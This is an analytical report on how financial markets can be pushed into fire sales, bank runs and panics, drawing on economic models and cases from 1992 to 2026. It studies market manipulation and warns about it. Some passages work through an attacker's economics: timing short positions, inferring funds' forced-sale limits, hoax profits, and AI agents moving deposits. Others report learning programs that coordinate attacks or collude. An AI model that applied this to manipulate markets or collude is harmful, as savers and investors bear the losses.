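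The survivor does better by selling its own eight shares at the same time as the victim, which drives the price down to 100. Both traders receive 108 a share on average. The survivor then buys ten shares as the price climbs from 100 to 110, paying 105 on average. It ends up with the same ten shares at the same final price of 110, but it is 32 better off than if it had waited, and the victim is 32 worse off.

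The predator keeps selling even when the price is below 110, because it knows the victim's remaining sales will push the price lower. The long-term investors as a group neither gain nor lose, since they buy as the price falls and sell at the same prices as it recovers.

This is consistent with the result that a trader can't profit by selling and buying back. Brunnermeier and Pedersen built their model so that nobody could make money from their own price impact, and the predator's entire profit comes from the victim's price impact. For this reason, they treat predatory trading as distinct from price manipulation. Hall's 2024 speech describes an imaginary algorithm, Flo, that studies which traders will have to sell. Flo is a predatory trader in this sense.

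Competition among predators reduces the profit from this trade. In another of their examples, with two predators and one victim, the price drops 3.3 points below the level where it settles. With 18 predators and nine victims, and the same total holdings and capacity, it drops less than 0.3 points below that level. Each predator wants to buy before the others do, so they all stop selling sooner. If several survivors have plenty of unused capacity, they buy immediately instead of selling, and the price rises. A fund in trouble then does best to announce its sale in advance.

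Predators could avoid this competition if they all waited to buy until the victim had finished selling. Unspoken cooperation of this kind can't arise in the model because traders don't see each other's orders, but Brunnermeier and Pedersen thought it might arise if they did. Trading algorithms that learned to collude could therefore affect fire sales as well as ordinary prices.

Predatory traders can also cause the forced sales they profit from. In an extension of the model, a trader has to liquidate once its wealth falls below a set level. The more traders the market expects to fail, the more wealth each of the others needs to survive, because there will be more forced selling and fewer buyers. Depending on what everyone expects, one trader's loss can then bring down three others that would have been safe, or none of them. Two strong traders might force a third to liquidate by selling together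 when neither could do it alone.

Brunnermeier and Pedersen write that before 1933, rings of American speculators deliberately triggered forced sales. A ring would pick a share that other investors had bought with borrowed money and sell it short. The price fell, the investors received margin calls, and their forced sales pushed the price down further. Joe Kennedy, the first head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, introduced a rule against short selling in a falling market to stop these "bear raids".

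The evidence for more recent predation is mostly anecdotal. *Business Week* wrote that when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was in trouble in 1998, Goldman Sachs and other firms that dealt with it sold the same assets it was selling. Goldman admitted selling but said it had acted honourably and had no confidential information. One of the fund's principals compared its position to selling hurricane insurance in a world where "the people who know you have sold the insurance can make it happen".

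Price charts alone can't show that a predator was at work, because a price can also fall and partly recover without one. In the two-trader example, it goes from 116 to 108 and back to 110 even if the survivor waits. The same limit applies to the comparison in *When Everyone Runs for the Exit* (2009), which plots the returns on a common stock-picking strategy in August 2007, when many hedge funds cut similar positions at once, beside the price path that the 2005 model predicts.

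### What a rescuer does to the trade

The predator profits only if the victim sells. Suppose the predator sells its eight shares first, pushing the price from 116 to 108, and a rescuer then lends the victim enough to keep its shares. The predator has to buy back its eight shares as the price rises from 108 to 116, so it makes nothing. If the rescuer also buys shares, the predator loses money. Brunnermeier and Pedersen note that bailing out one or two traders, or even just coordinating the others, can save many vulnerable firms and deprive the predators of their profit.

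Hong Kong's authorities bought shares in August 1998 to counter what they called a "double play" by hedge funds. They accused the funds of selling the Hong Kong dollar to drive up local interest rates while holding short positions in share-index futures. The Hong Kong dollar is tied to the US dollar under a system that automatically raises local interest rates when people sell the currency heavily, and higher rates tend to lower share prices. The funds would not have needed to break the link to the US dollar, because a few days of high interest rates could be enough for the short positions to pay off.

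Between 14 and 28 August the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which acts as the territory's central bank, bought about HK$118 billion (US$15 billion) of shares in companies in the Hang Seng index. The index rose almost 18%, from about 6,660 at the close on 13 August to about 7,830 at the close on 28 August. Anyone who had gone short just before the purchases began and still held the position lost heavily.

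The purchases don't prove the accusation. Hong Kong was in recession during the Asian financial crisis, so an investor who simply expected the economy to get worse had good reason to bet against both the currency and the shares. To show a double play, investigators would need evidence that funds sold the currency in order to move the shares. But the scheme that officials described is plausible. It relied less on forced sellers than on a monetary rule that everyone knew, which would have pushed share prices down as leverage does in a fire sale.

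### The gilt crisis of 2022

In 2022, a spiral of forced sales began in the market for gilts (UK government bonds) without anyone attacking it. Pension schemes that owe payments decades ahead had put money into liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrow to buy long-dated gilts. On 23 September, the government announced large tax cuts and extra borrowing in its "mini-budget". *Risks from leverage* (Breeden, 2022) reports that the yield on 30-year gilts rose by 1.3 percentage points in a few days. The funds' losses increased their leverage, so they had to raise cash or sell gilts.

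The pension schemes behind the funds had enough assets, and higher yields even improved their finances by reducing the present value of future pensions. But they could not get money to the funds quickly enough. Breeden put most of the blame on pooled funds, which made up only 10% to 15% of the LDI market. Each pooled fund had many small investors, who normally had a week or two to pay in more money, and prices moved far faster than that.

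Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker (2024), in *Fire sales of safe assets*, reconstructed the episode from records of almost every trade. LDI funds had about £300 billion of assets and leverage (L in the formula) of just under 2 at the start of September, rising to 2.8 at the peak. That is far below the 10 in the worked example, but the spiral still happened because the funds owned so much of the market (H), including 43% of the third of gilts in which they were most heavily invested.

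In the five weeks after the mini-budget, the funds sold about £25 billion of gilts, about 30% of it in the first five days. Other investors suffered too. Pinter's *An anatomy of the 2022 gilt market crisis* found that trading costs rose sharply, especially on small trades, and that the spread of prices paid across the market more than doubled within days.

Some of the fall reflected real news about government borrowing. To isolate the effect of forced selling, Pinter and colleagues compared gilts of similar maturity, traded in the same hour, that differed mainly in how much of them LDI funds had owned before the crisis. By 27 September, the gilts that the funds held heavily were trading almost 7% cheaper than the others. This gap closed by the end of October, which suggests that it came from pressure to sell, not from inside knowledge about the bonds. The 7% figure probably understates the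 effect, because forced selling can also lower the prices of the comparison gilts. A cruder comparison that ignores maturity gives 16.7%, which is almost certainly too high. They estimate that forced selling caused about half of the fall in long-dated gilt prices.

Hedge funds were well placed to profit because they had entered the crisis with roughly £200 billion of bets against gilts, mostly through derivatives, which gained as prices fell. But they did not behave quite like the predators in the 2005 model, since they were net buyers of gilts from the funds and dealers who needed to sell. Their timing looks strategic. They bought £8.6 billion of gilts in the two weeks after the mini-budget, 44% of it on the morning of 28 September, before the Bank of England announced at 11 am that it would buy. Five hedge funds made about two-thirds of that morning's purchases. A fund that bought long-dated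 gilts that morning and sold them at the end of the day would have earned about 40% without borrowing.

Pinter and colleagues suspect that some hedge funds waited to buy at the lowest prices of the fire sale, perhaps by guessing when the Bank would act. They don't suggest that the funds had inside information about the Bank's plans, and they describe their evidence as indicative. Caution could also explain some of the delay, since even a well-funded buyer may fear that prices will fall further.

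The 2005 model requires outside capital to be scarce, but in the 2022 episode hedge funds had capital and held much of it back. An attacker might therefore get a deep fire sale even in a market where many investors could afford to stop it.

The Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of gilts over 13 days. The discount on the gilts that liability-driven investment (LDI) funds favoured vanished when the buying began, then reopened and reached 7.8% on 11 October before fading. A short seller who closed out in the first hours of the rescue would have missed that second fall, and one who stayed in would have had to judge when the rescue would work.

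Gilt sales in spring 2026 show how much the speed of selling matters. The Bank of England reported in July that hedge funds sold about twice as many gilts after the conflict in the Middle East began as insurers and pension funds had sold before the Bank intervened in 2022. But the 2026 sales took a month, while the 2022 sales happened within a week, and the market coped in 2026. Buyers were available, and LDI funds had larger reserves. Margin calls on interest-rate derivatives came to about £0.4 billion in the first days of the conflict, compared with about £13 billion in the 2022 crisis.

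The conditions for another spiral still exist. Hedge funds' net borrowing against gilts fell by about 40% from £100 billion but had climbed back to around £85 billion by late June. A small number of funds with similar strategies account for much of the leverage.

### The crypto crash of October 2025

The same spiral happens automatically on cryptocurrency exchanges. When a trader's collateral runs low, the exchange's software closes the position at any hour, so the trader has no time to ask investors for more money.

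On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin fell by more than 10% within hours, and many smaller coins fell much further. Exchanges closed more than $19 billion of leveraged positions in about a day, according to CoinGlass, a data firm. When losing traders' collateral did not cover what they owed, some exchanges also closed winning positions. This is a serious problem for an attacker, because an exchange could close their short position partway through a crash they had correctly predicted.

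The public trigger and the wave of automatic sales are well established, but claims of a deliberate attack are much less so. One trader opened large short positions in bitcoin and ether shortly before the tariff announcement and reportedly made more than $100 million. This raised suspicions that the trader had inside knowledge of the tariff, but such knowledge would not mean that the trader caused the crash.

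Other traders alleged a coordinated attack on Binance, the largest crypto exchange. Binance accepted USDe, a token designed to stay worth about a dollar, as collateral and valued it at the price on its own market. USDe dropped to about 65 cents there while staying close to a dollar elsewhere. Customers who had borrowed against it then had too little collateral, so Binance's software closed their positions. Binance paid about $283 million in compensation. It said the worst falls in USDe and similar tokens came after the wider market had hit its low.

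Binance has an interest in that version of events. If the timing is accurate, the fall in USDe can't have started the crash, though it deepened the losses on one exchange. Panicked and deliberate selling could have produced the same prices, but account records would show the difference if those who sold the token had also taken short positions that gained from the forced sales.

### The attacker's share of the work

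In the worked example, the attacker must sell 20 to cause the first 2% fall. If no leveraged fund owns the asset, the attacker buys back at the same average price and makes nothing. With one fund at its limit, the fund sells another 46, the price falls by 6.4% in total, and the attacker makes about 0.9 after allowing for the price rise caused by buying back. With two such funds, the same initial sale triggers 163 of forced selling and earns the attacker about 3.

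The attacker takes a short position, sells enough to start a fall, and decides when to buy back. Most of the selling comes from leveraged investors who are forced to sell. In the two cases with the best-documented triggers, a budget started one fall and a tariff threat started the other, so an attacker would not have needed to start either. A trader who already held a short position could have waited for the news and then sold a little more. This is cheaper than starting a fall alone and much harder to distinguish from ordinary trading.

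The attacker also needs to know which funds are close to a limit that would force them to sell, and funds try to hide that. Brunnermeier and Pedersen explain large hedge funds' secrecy, and their use of several banks, partly as protection against predatory traders. An AI that could infer those limits from trading patterns would remove some of that protection. A wrong guess is costly. If the funds can withstand a 3% fall and the attacker's selling lowers the price by only 2%, no fund is forced to sell, and the attacker has paid the costs of selling and buying back a large position without profiting.

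## Runs on banks, funds and currencies

An attacker who wants a fire sale has to find investors who are close to a limit that forces them to sell. A run can start even if no one is near a limit, because people may withdraw simply out of fear that others will. Currencies with a fixed exchange rate are open to runs too. People sell the currency to the central bank, which has to buy it with a limited stock of foreign money.

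### How a run fulfils itself

Suppose 100 people each deposit £1 in a bank, which lends the money out. The loans will bring in £110 if the bank waits for borrowers to repay, but only £80 if it sells them this week. Each depositor can withdraw their £1 at any time, and those who stay share whatever is left at the end.

If nobody withdraws early, each of the 100 depositors ends up with £1.10. To pay one depositor £1 early, the bank has to sell loans that would later have brought in about £1.38. If ten people withdraw early, the other 90 still get about £1.07 each. If 27 do, the other 73 get slightly less than £1 each and would have done better to withdraw early. If 80 do, nothing remains for the last 20.

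A depositor who expects few withdrawals should therefore stay, and one who expects more than about a quarter of the others to leave should leave too. Either expectation comes true if everybody holds it. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig set out this argument in 1983. In their model, even a well-run bank is exposed to runs because it does the useful job of turning slow loans into cash on demand. They thought almost anything that changed expectations could start a run, including a bad earnings report, a run at another bank or even sunspots, so a rumour could start one too.

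This theory is not much help to an attacker or a regulator, because it shows that a sound bank can fail but not how much pressure it would take to make one fail.

### How weak the target has to be

In 1998 Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin removed much of this uncertainty in a model of currency attacks. Diamond and Dybvig's depositors all know exactly how strong their bank is. Morris and Shin instead gave each speculator a slightly different and slightly inaccurate reading of the target's strength, so nobody could be sure what the others had seen. Only one outcome is then possible for any given strength, with everyone attacking below a certain threshold and nobody attacking above it.

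*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) uses a version of this model that is simple enough to solve by hand. In this version, θ is the share of investors who must leave to cause a crisis, so a bank with θ = 0.3 fails once 30% of its investors have left. Staying costs an investor c, such as the interest on a loan, and brings in b if there is no crisis. Leaving earns zero whether or not there is a crisis.

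An investor whose reading is exactly at the threshold cannot tell whether most others have seen something better or worse. To that investor, any share of the others running, from none to all, is equally likely, so the chance that the share stays below θ is θ. Staying is therefore worth θ × b − c on average, which is zero when θ equals c/b. If c is half of b, investors run on any bank that would fail with fewer than half of them gone.

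A bank with a θ of 0.3 could survive losing a quarter of its deposits, but in this model it loses all of them. A bank at 0.6 keeps all its deposits because nobody starts a run. An attacker would gain nothing by slightly weakening a bank at 0.9, while the same damage to a bank at 0.52 could destroy it. Nobody can measure θ this precisely in practice, so the attacker would have to guess which banks are vulnerable.

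The threshold also depends on people having separate information. If they all rely heavily on the same public signal, both outcomes become possible again, as in Diamond and Dybvig's bank. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to push markets in that direction because AI systems tend to share data and methods.

### One large attacker

Giancarlo Corsetti, Amil Dasgupta, Morris and Shin added a single large speculator to the currency model in *Does One Soros Make a Difference?* (2004). Small speculators attack stronger currencies when the large one is in the market, even if they can't see what it is doing. This effect can be small or zero, depending on how well informed the large and small speculators are. It becomes much larger if the large speculator moves first and the others can watch.

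In the simple model above, suppose one investor holds 20% of the money and everyone sees that investor withdraw. The rest now need to withdraw less to cause a crisis, so with c/b still at 0.5, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.6. This assumes that the others infer nothing from the withdrawal. If they suspect that the large investor knew something they didn't, the threshold rises further.

Visibility costs the attacker something, though. A trader who is still building a short position gets worse prices once other people notice the selling.

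### Sterling in September 1992

George Soros, the investor in the paper's title, became famous for betting against the pound. Britain had joined the European Exchange Rate Mechanism in 1990 and promised to keep the pound above 2.778 German marks. By 1992 the promise was publicly known to be weak. Britain was in recession and needed lower interest rates, while Germany was keeping its rates high to control inflation after reunification. Most British mortgages had variable rates, so raising rates to defend the pound hurt households almost at once.

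On 16 September the Bank of England bought pounds all day. The government raised its main interest rate from 10% to 12% and announced a further rise to 15%, but investors kept selling. That evening Britain suspended its membership. Within weeks the pound was more than 10% below its old floor. Soros's Quantum Fund had bet about $10 billion against it and made about $1 billion. The Treasury later estimated the cost to taxpayers at £3.3 billion.

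The fixed rate solved the problem that usually ruins short sellers who try to push a price down. While the Bank was defending the floor, it had to buy every pound on offer at about 2.778 marks, so even very large sales barely moved the price. If the defence had worked, speculators could have bought their pounds back for roughly what they had sold them for and lost little more than the cost of borrowing them, which at 10% a year is about 0.2% a week. They stood to gain 10% if the defence failed, so a one-in-fifty chance of that happening within the week was enough to break even.

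The same odds attracted banks, companies and other investment funds, which also sold pounds. According to press reports of Treasury papers, the Bank of England spent about £27 billion defending the pound, roughly five times the Quantum Fund's bet. Soros may have hastened the pound's fall, but it would probably have fallen without him.

### Programs that learn to attack together

The speculators who attacked the pound in 1992 understood what would happen if it broke through its floor. Yang (2024), in *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises*, tested whether programs without that understanding would also learn to attack. Two Q-learning traders repeatedly chose whether to attack. Each attack cost 18, and a successful one earned the attacker a prize, whose size can represent the pressure on a fixed exchange rate. When the prize was between 0 and 100, an attack succeeded only if both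 traders joined in, so a trader who attacked alone lost the 18.

The traders could not communicate, did not know the rules, and learned only from their own profits. In the basic experiment, a pair played for a fixed prize until neither trader's preferred choice had changed for 10,000 rounds. Yang ran 1,000 such sessions for each setting.

The pairs of programs rarely settled on attacking when the prize was below 36, and almost always did when it was above 36. At 36, attacking breaks even against a partner who decides by coin toss, since half of 36 is 18. Both programs behave much like that partner early in training, when they choose mostly at random.

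People seem more cautious than the programs. Yang cites an experiment by Kim and Palfrey in which both players in a similar game took the risky action only 12% of the time. The comparison is loose because laboratory volunteers, unlike the programs, don't get tens of thousands of practice rounds against the same partner. When Yang made the programs stop experimenting almost immediately, they also rarely attacked. They had learned that doing nothing reliably earned zero, and they didn't try attacking again. Yang infers that cheaper training would make such attacks more likely.

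In other experiments, the prize changed every round and each trader saw only a noisy reading of it. The programs attacked more readily than human volunteers had in a comparable study when the readings were poor, but held back more when they were accurate. If that carries over to real markets, learning programs would attack most readily when information is worst, as it often is during market stress.

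When the programs saw only a shared number unrelated to the prize, they attacked every time. Yang also concludes from this that they are vulnerable to market sentiment, but they attacked whatever the number was, so they were ignoring it. The average prize was 50 and an attack cost 18, so attacking every round was profitable as long as both traders did it.

These traders profit from the crisis they cause, so the experiment is unusually close to the threat of deliberate stress. But Yang gave them only two actions, one of which was "attack". An agent in a real market would have to discover the attack among countless possible trades, and it would need far more than one partner. The experiment does not test whether learning programs find destabilising strategies through ordinary buying and selling.

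### When some investors can leave faster

Most people in a run are not attacking anyone. They just want their money back. Danielsson and Uthemann study how such a run changes when some investors use AI to get out quickly. Let μ be the share of AI investors. An AI that tries to leave always succeeds, while a human succeeds with probability p. A human who fails is no worse off than one who stayed. The threshold becomes

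θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ].

The part in square brackets is the share of money that would get out if everyone tried to leave, which is 60% with no AI and a p of 0.6. An investor at the threshold still thinks every share of the others is equally likely to be trying to leave, so the outflow is equally likely to be anything from zero to 60%. The chance that it stays below θ is θ/0.6. The investor is indifferent between staying and leaving when this chance equals c/b. If c/b is 0.5, the threshold is 0.30.

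With only AI investors, the outflow could be anything up to 100%, and the threshold rises to 0.50. Each increase of ten percentage points in the share of AI investors raises the threshold by 0.02. A bank that would fail if 40% of its money left is safe from a run when all its investors are human, but it reaches the threshold when half are AI. Human investors with the same temperament then have more reason to leave because the AI investors can drain the bank faster.

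The effect of AI depends on how slow people are. When p is 0.9, replacing every human with an AI raises the threshold only from 0.45 to 0.50.

AI could also give investors more accurate information about the bank. In the model, this doesn't change the threshold, but it makes investors' response more abrupt, since fewer of them leave a safe bank by mistake and almost all of them leave an unsafe one. A regulator who watches for early withdrawals might see fewer of them.

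The model assumes that AI and human investors face the same costs and gains, and that an AI can always withdraw its money, no matter how many others are trying to. It also leaves out any response by the bank or the authorities. Nobody in the model holds a short position, and running never earns more than zero, so it describes ordinary investors rather than an attacker. Danielsson and Uthemann argue separately that a small amount of coordinated misinformation could push investors past the threshold. This follows the model's logic, but they did not model the person spreading the misinformation or calculate whether doing so would be profitable. A higher threshold would help that person, because the target would not have to be weakened as much before investors ran.

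### Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank lost its deposits very quickly in a run that did not involve AI agents. The Californian bank had about $173 billion of deposits at the end of 2022, mostly from technology companies and their investors, and about 94% of the money was above the deposit insurance limit. It had bought long-dated bonds when interest rates were low. By the end of 2022, its unrecorded losses on the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were about $15 billion, almost as much as its entire capital. Anyone could find these figures in its accounts.

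On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise new capital. Several venture capital firms advised the companies they had invested in to move their money. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of all deposits, and asked to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, when regulators closed the bank. In 2008, customers of Washington Mutual, a larger bank, withdrew $16.7 billion over about ten days before it failed.

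Short sellers made about $500 million on paper, according to S3 Partners, a data firm. But trading in the shares stopped on 10 March, so many short sellers could not immediately buy shares back and collect their profit. There is no public evidence that short sellers started the run. The venture capital firms acted much like the large, visible investor in the currency model, but they had an obvious innocent motive, since the companies they had funded might have been unable to pay staff.

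The episode suggests a limit to Danielsson and Uthemann's result. Customers withdrew only $42 billion of the roughly $142 billion they asked for. Most of the rest stayed in because the bank ran out of cash, not because people were slow to act. If every customer had used an AI agent, the bank might have closed by lunchtime on the first day, but most of the agents would still have failed to get their customers' money out. The assumption that an AI always gets its money out makes sense only when AI investors hold a small share of the money or the bank has a lot of cash.

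### How AI investors behave in a run

Danielsson and Uthemann assume that AI investors reason as the theory prescribes. In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues tested how two kinds of AI behave when deciding whether to leave a fund.

The fund had 50 investors, 30 of whom could either take £1 early or wait. (The experiment had no currency, but pounds make it easier to follow.) If nobody left early, waiting paid £2 × θ, where θ now measures the strength of the economy from 0 to 1. To pay out £1 early, the fund had to sell £1.25 of assets, and those who waited bore the loss. Everyone should leave if θ is below 0.5. If it is above about 0.77, everyone should wait, even if all the others leave. Between those values, the right choice depends on what the others do.

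Anand and colleagues trained groups of Q-learning investors for 500,000 rounds and repeated the training 25 times. The investors learned to act together, and all switched from leaving to waiting at a θ of about 0.56. The researchers then added a risk of default, so that waiting paid £2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise. The average payoff from waiting was the same as before, but the investors kept leaving up to a θ of about 0.85, well into the range where waiting is better whatever anyone else does.

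This happens because each default cuts a Q-learner's estimate of the value of waiting by 10%. At a θ of 0.85, waiting is worth £1.70 on average if the others wait too. Six defaults in a row reduce the estimate from £1.70 to about 90p, less than the certain £1 from leaving. The investor then starts leaving, and because it experiments less as training goes on, it seldom corrects the estimate. Psychologists and economists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove and afterwards avoided cold ones too.

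A less severe loss weakens the effect. When the fund paid 75p instead of nothing after a default, with the average return unchanged, the investors switched to waiting below 0.77. Continued experimentation would also help correct the mistake, but Anand and colleagues consider that unrealistic because experimenting costs money. The result is strong evidence about this simple learning rule, but weaker evidence about whatever learning method a large fund might use.

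The language-model investors were copies of DeepSeek's R1, each with the same instructions. Default risk made almost no difference to them, because they worked out the average payoff instead of learning from bad experiences. They all left when the economy was weak and all waited when it was strong. In the middle range, some waited because they expected the group to settle on the best joint outcome, while others left because they assumed a coin toss or the worst case.

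The agents disagreed because they had no common basis for predicting how many others would leave. Their arithmetic was correct. At a θ of 0.60, for instance, they calculated that waiting stops being worthwhile once 20 others leave. When each received its own noisy reading of θ instead of the exact figure, they all expected the others to leave below some cut-off, and their behaviour closely matched Morris and Shin's theory.

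Wording also mattered, as the agents left less often when the instructions described the same choice without mentioning funds or money. An attacker who can influence what many agents read might therefore be able to supply the shared expectation they lack. The experiment did not test this, and it used only one language model.

None of these investors gained from the run. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the work and describes the Q-learners' rush to leave as a "lose-lose" outcome, in contrast to collusion, where the programs profit together. Someone outside the fund with a short position in its assets could still profit from investors that leave so easily.

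### Agents that move deposits

Michael Barr, the US Federal Reserve governor who led the Fed's review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, gave a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (Barr, 2026). Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported his warning that even legitimate AI agents acting for retail customers could accelerate bank runs and overwhelm traditional safeguards. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reported that an agent might notice a better interest rate elsewhere or a sign of strain at the bank and move the money by itself.

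The danger may come more from how closely agents watch banks than from how fast they transfer money. In the models, every depositor is always deciding whether to leave, but most people rarely think about their bank, and banks rely on that. An agent that checks every hour would end that inattention. Insured depositors have little reason to join a run, but an agent looking for a higher rate might move their money anyway.

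A bank run triggered by AI agents would require many people to give an agent control of their savings. *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) reports that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia make it unlikely that agents such as Meta's Muse will empty banks soon.

The legitimate agents Barr described are trying to protect their customers, not make a bank fail. But according to EconoTimes, he also said that major banks had found agents trying to act in retail accounts without verifiable authorisation. An attacker who controlled agents with 20% of a bank's deposits would have the same power as the large investor whose departure raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6. An attacker who could falsify information that many agents relied on might not need to control them.

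## False news as a trigger

Pushing down a major share index by trading is very expensive. In the earlier example of an index with $500 billion of daily trading, the square-root law implies that a 1% fall would take a sell order equal to a day's trading. On 23 April 2013, one false message on Twitter briefly lowered US share prices by about 1%.

A short seller needs the price to stay down long enough to buy back the shares. Share prices tend to recover as soon as a credible source denies a false story, but a bank run can continue after the denial.

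### Two hoaxes that lasted minutes

At 1:07 pm on April 23, 2013, hackers used the Associated Press news agency's Twitter account to falsely report that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Obama was injured. Users retweeted the message about 4,000 times in under a minute, according to *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* (2014). The Dow Jones index of 30 large US companies fell from 14,697 to 14,554, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013), and then quickly recovered. Oil prices and US government bond yields also dipped. The Associated Press (2013) says it denied the report at 1:12 pm.

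There is no public evidence that the hackers bet on the fall. Three years later, US prosecutors charged two members of the Syrian Electronic Army, a group that supported President Bashar al-Assad. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army* alleges a political motive for the hacking campaign. Prosecutors separately accused one of the men of extorting businesses, but the announcement mentions no trading around the tweet.

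The second hoax was a fake photograph, probably made with AI, of an explosion near the Pentagon. It spread on the morning of 22 May 2023. The S&P 500 index of large US companies fell about 0.3% and rebounded as news of the hoax emerged, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023). Local authorities debunked the story within 20 minutes, the fact-checker Kertscher found. Nobody has shown who made the image or that anyone profited from it. The evidence that it moved share prices is also weaker than for the 2013 hoax, because the index often moves 0.3% in a morning. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), a review of the risks from image generators, says only that the image coincided with a brief dip.

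The 2013 message was a line of plain text from a trusted news agency's account. The 2023 image first appeared on a Facebook account that also posted conspiracy theories, although accounts with millions of followers later shared it. Two cases can't prove much, but they suggest that a trusted source matters more than a convincing picture. AI makes pictures and text easier to fabricate, but it doesn't give an attacker a trusted account to publish them from.

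### Rumours about banks

Reporters could see that the White House was undamaged. A rumour about a bank is harder to disprove, because even a failing bank would say it was safe. The rumour can also cause withdrawals that make it true.

In Bulgaria, a run forced the central bank to take control of Corporate Commercial Bank, the country's fourth-largest lender, on 20 June 2014. A week later, customers of First Investment Bank, the third-largest, received text messages and emails urging them to take their money out. They withdrew 800 million leva (about €400 million) on 27 June, and the bank closed early, according to RANE's *Political turmoil in Bulgaria will continue to pressure banking sector* (2014).

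The government and the European Union assured depositors that their money was safe, and the European Commission approved a 3.3 billion leva credit line for Bulgarian banks, four times the amount withdrawn that Friday. Dozens of people still withdrew savings on the Monday, according to Reuters' *Bulgarian depositors withdraw savings as crisis simmers*, but the run was fading. Apart from closing early on Friday, the bank stayed open and had enough cash, according to the Nordic bank Nordea.

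The messages reached people who had just seen another large bank close, and they might have had little effect in a calmer month. Customers of that bank, Corporate Commercial Bank, could not access their deposits, and its assets were still frozen in August, according to LSE's *The fall of Bulgaria's government gives voters an opportunity* (2014). Officials blamed the earlier run on a feud between the bank's main owner and his rivals, as Gulf Times' *Accusations fly in Bulgaria's dramatic bank run* reported.

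Bulgaria's state security agency blamed the second run on a group led by a local broker, and police arrested several people, according to *How Bulgaria's Bank Run Affects Ukraine's European Dream* (Johnson's Russia List). The agency alleged that the group had spread negative information. A broker might well have had a financial motive, but it remains unclear whether anyone made money.

A short seller would have had to close the position quickly. First Investment Bank's shares rose 20% on the Monday, reversing most of their losses from the run. That implies an earlier fall of between 17% and 29%. Anyone who held on for a longer run would have lost most of the gain while depositors were still withdrawing money.

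In May 2019, a rumour spread on WhatsApp that the British lender Metro Bank was about to fail, and customers went to branches in west London to empty their accounts and safe deposit boxes. The bank was already in trouble. An accounting error disclosed in January had wiped more than £1.5 billion off its market value, and it needed to raise £350 million from investors (Withers, 2019, *Metro shares slip after British bank moves to reassure customers*). The photographed queues contained "tens, not thousands" of people, according to Bloomberg News' *A WhatsApp Rumor Challenges a Challenger Bank* (2019).

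The bank denied the rumour over the weekend, but on Monday its shares fell 11% to 475p, their lowest close yet, according to City AM's *Metro Bank shares sink to fresh all-time lows after Whatsapp rumours*. Later that week the bank raised £375 million by selling new shares at 500p. There is no public evidence that whoever started the rumour had bet against the shares, and doubts about the fundraising may have caused some of Monday's fall.

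### What a bet on each hoax could have earned

The table shows the largest possible profit on a short position of 10 million in local currency, opened before the false report and closed at the lowest price.

| False report | Largest fall | Most the bet could gain | Time to close the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House tweet, 2013 | 1% (Dow Jones) | 100,000 | Minutes |
| Pentagon image, 2023 | 0.3% (S&P 500) | 30,000 | Minutes |
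| First Investment Bank messages, 2014 | 17% to 29% (its shares) | 1.7 to 2.9 million | Until the next trading day |
| Metro Bank rumour, 2019 | 11% (its shares) | 1.1 million | A few days |

For a bet of the same size, the bank rumours look far more profitable, but few people could short 10 million of a small bank's shares without moving the price themselves. A share index can absorb a much larger bet. For the index in the earlier example, buying back $1 billion of futures would normally raise the price by less than 0.05%, so a perfectly timed bet of that size on the 2013 tweet might have made more than $9 million. This estimate is probably too high, because fewer people trade at normal prices during a panic.

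Trade-based manipulation usually lacks the combination of a price that is cheap to move and a deep market for betting on that price. A false report about a national emergency can provide both. But the attacker would have to buy back the assets they sold short within minutes, and a large short position opened just before a hoax is an obvious lead for investigators.

An older case shows that a person can profit by spreading false news. In August 2000, a man who had bet that shares in Emulex, a US maker of networking equipment, would fall issued a false press release about the company. The shares lost about 60% of their value within minutes, and he made roughly $240,000. The FBI arrested him within a week. The hoax hurt one company's shareholders but did not cause wider market stress.

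### The Citrini essay

On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". The essay describes an imagined 2028 in which AI agents have replaced so many office workers that consumer spending collapses and borrowers can't repay their loans. Citrini told readers it was a scenario, not a prediction. The next day the Dow fell 1.7%, more than it had after the false tweet in 2013, and closed at its low for the day.

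Press reports differed on how much the essay contributed to the fall. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) said the fall might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Slashdot's *Viral Doomsday Report Lays Bare Wall Street's Deep Anxiety About AI Future*, said the essay "helped trigger" the drop. DePorre (2026), in *Global Intelligence Crisis takes the market down*, called the essay the primary reason. But according to TheStreet Pro's *More than Citrini, beyond cybersecurity and what to do now*, the financial media spent most of the day blaming President Trump's efforts to preserve his tariffs.

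The best evidence for the link is which shares fell. Semafor's *Viral AI thought experiment drives tech sell-off* (2026) reported that the losses were concentrated in sectors the essay described. *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) reported that the software firms Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each lost more than 9%. Tariffs don't obviously explain why software companies did so badly. But fear of AI had already hurt one sector after another that winter, so some of these shares might have fallen without the essay.

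Timing is less useful for identifying the cause than it was in 2013, because the essay came out while markets were closed and Monday's prices also reflected everything else that had happened over the weekend. A better test would compare the companies named in the essay with similar ones that weren't, much as researchers compared similar gilts to isolate the effect of forced selling in 2022. Without that comparison, it is reasonable to think that the essay affected which shares fell, but how much of the 1.7% it caused is unknown.

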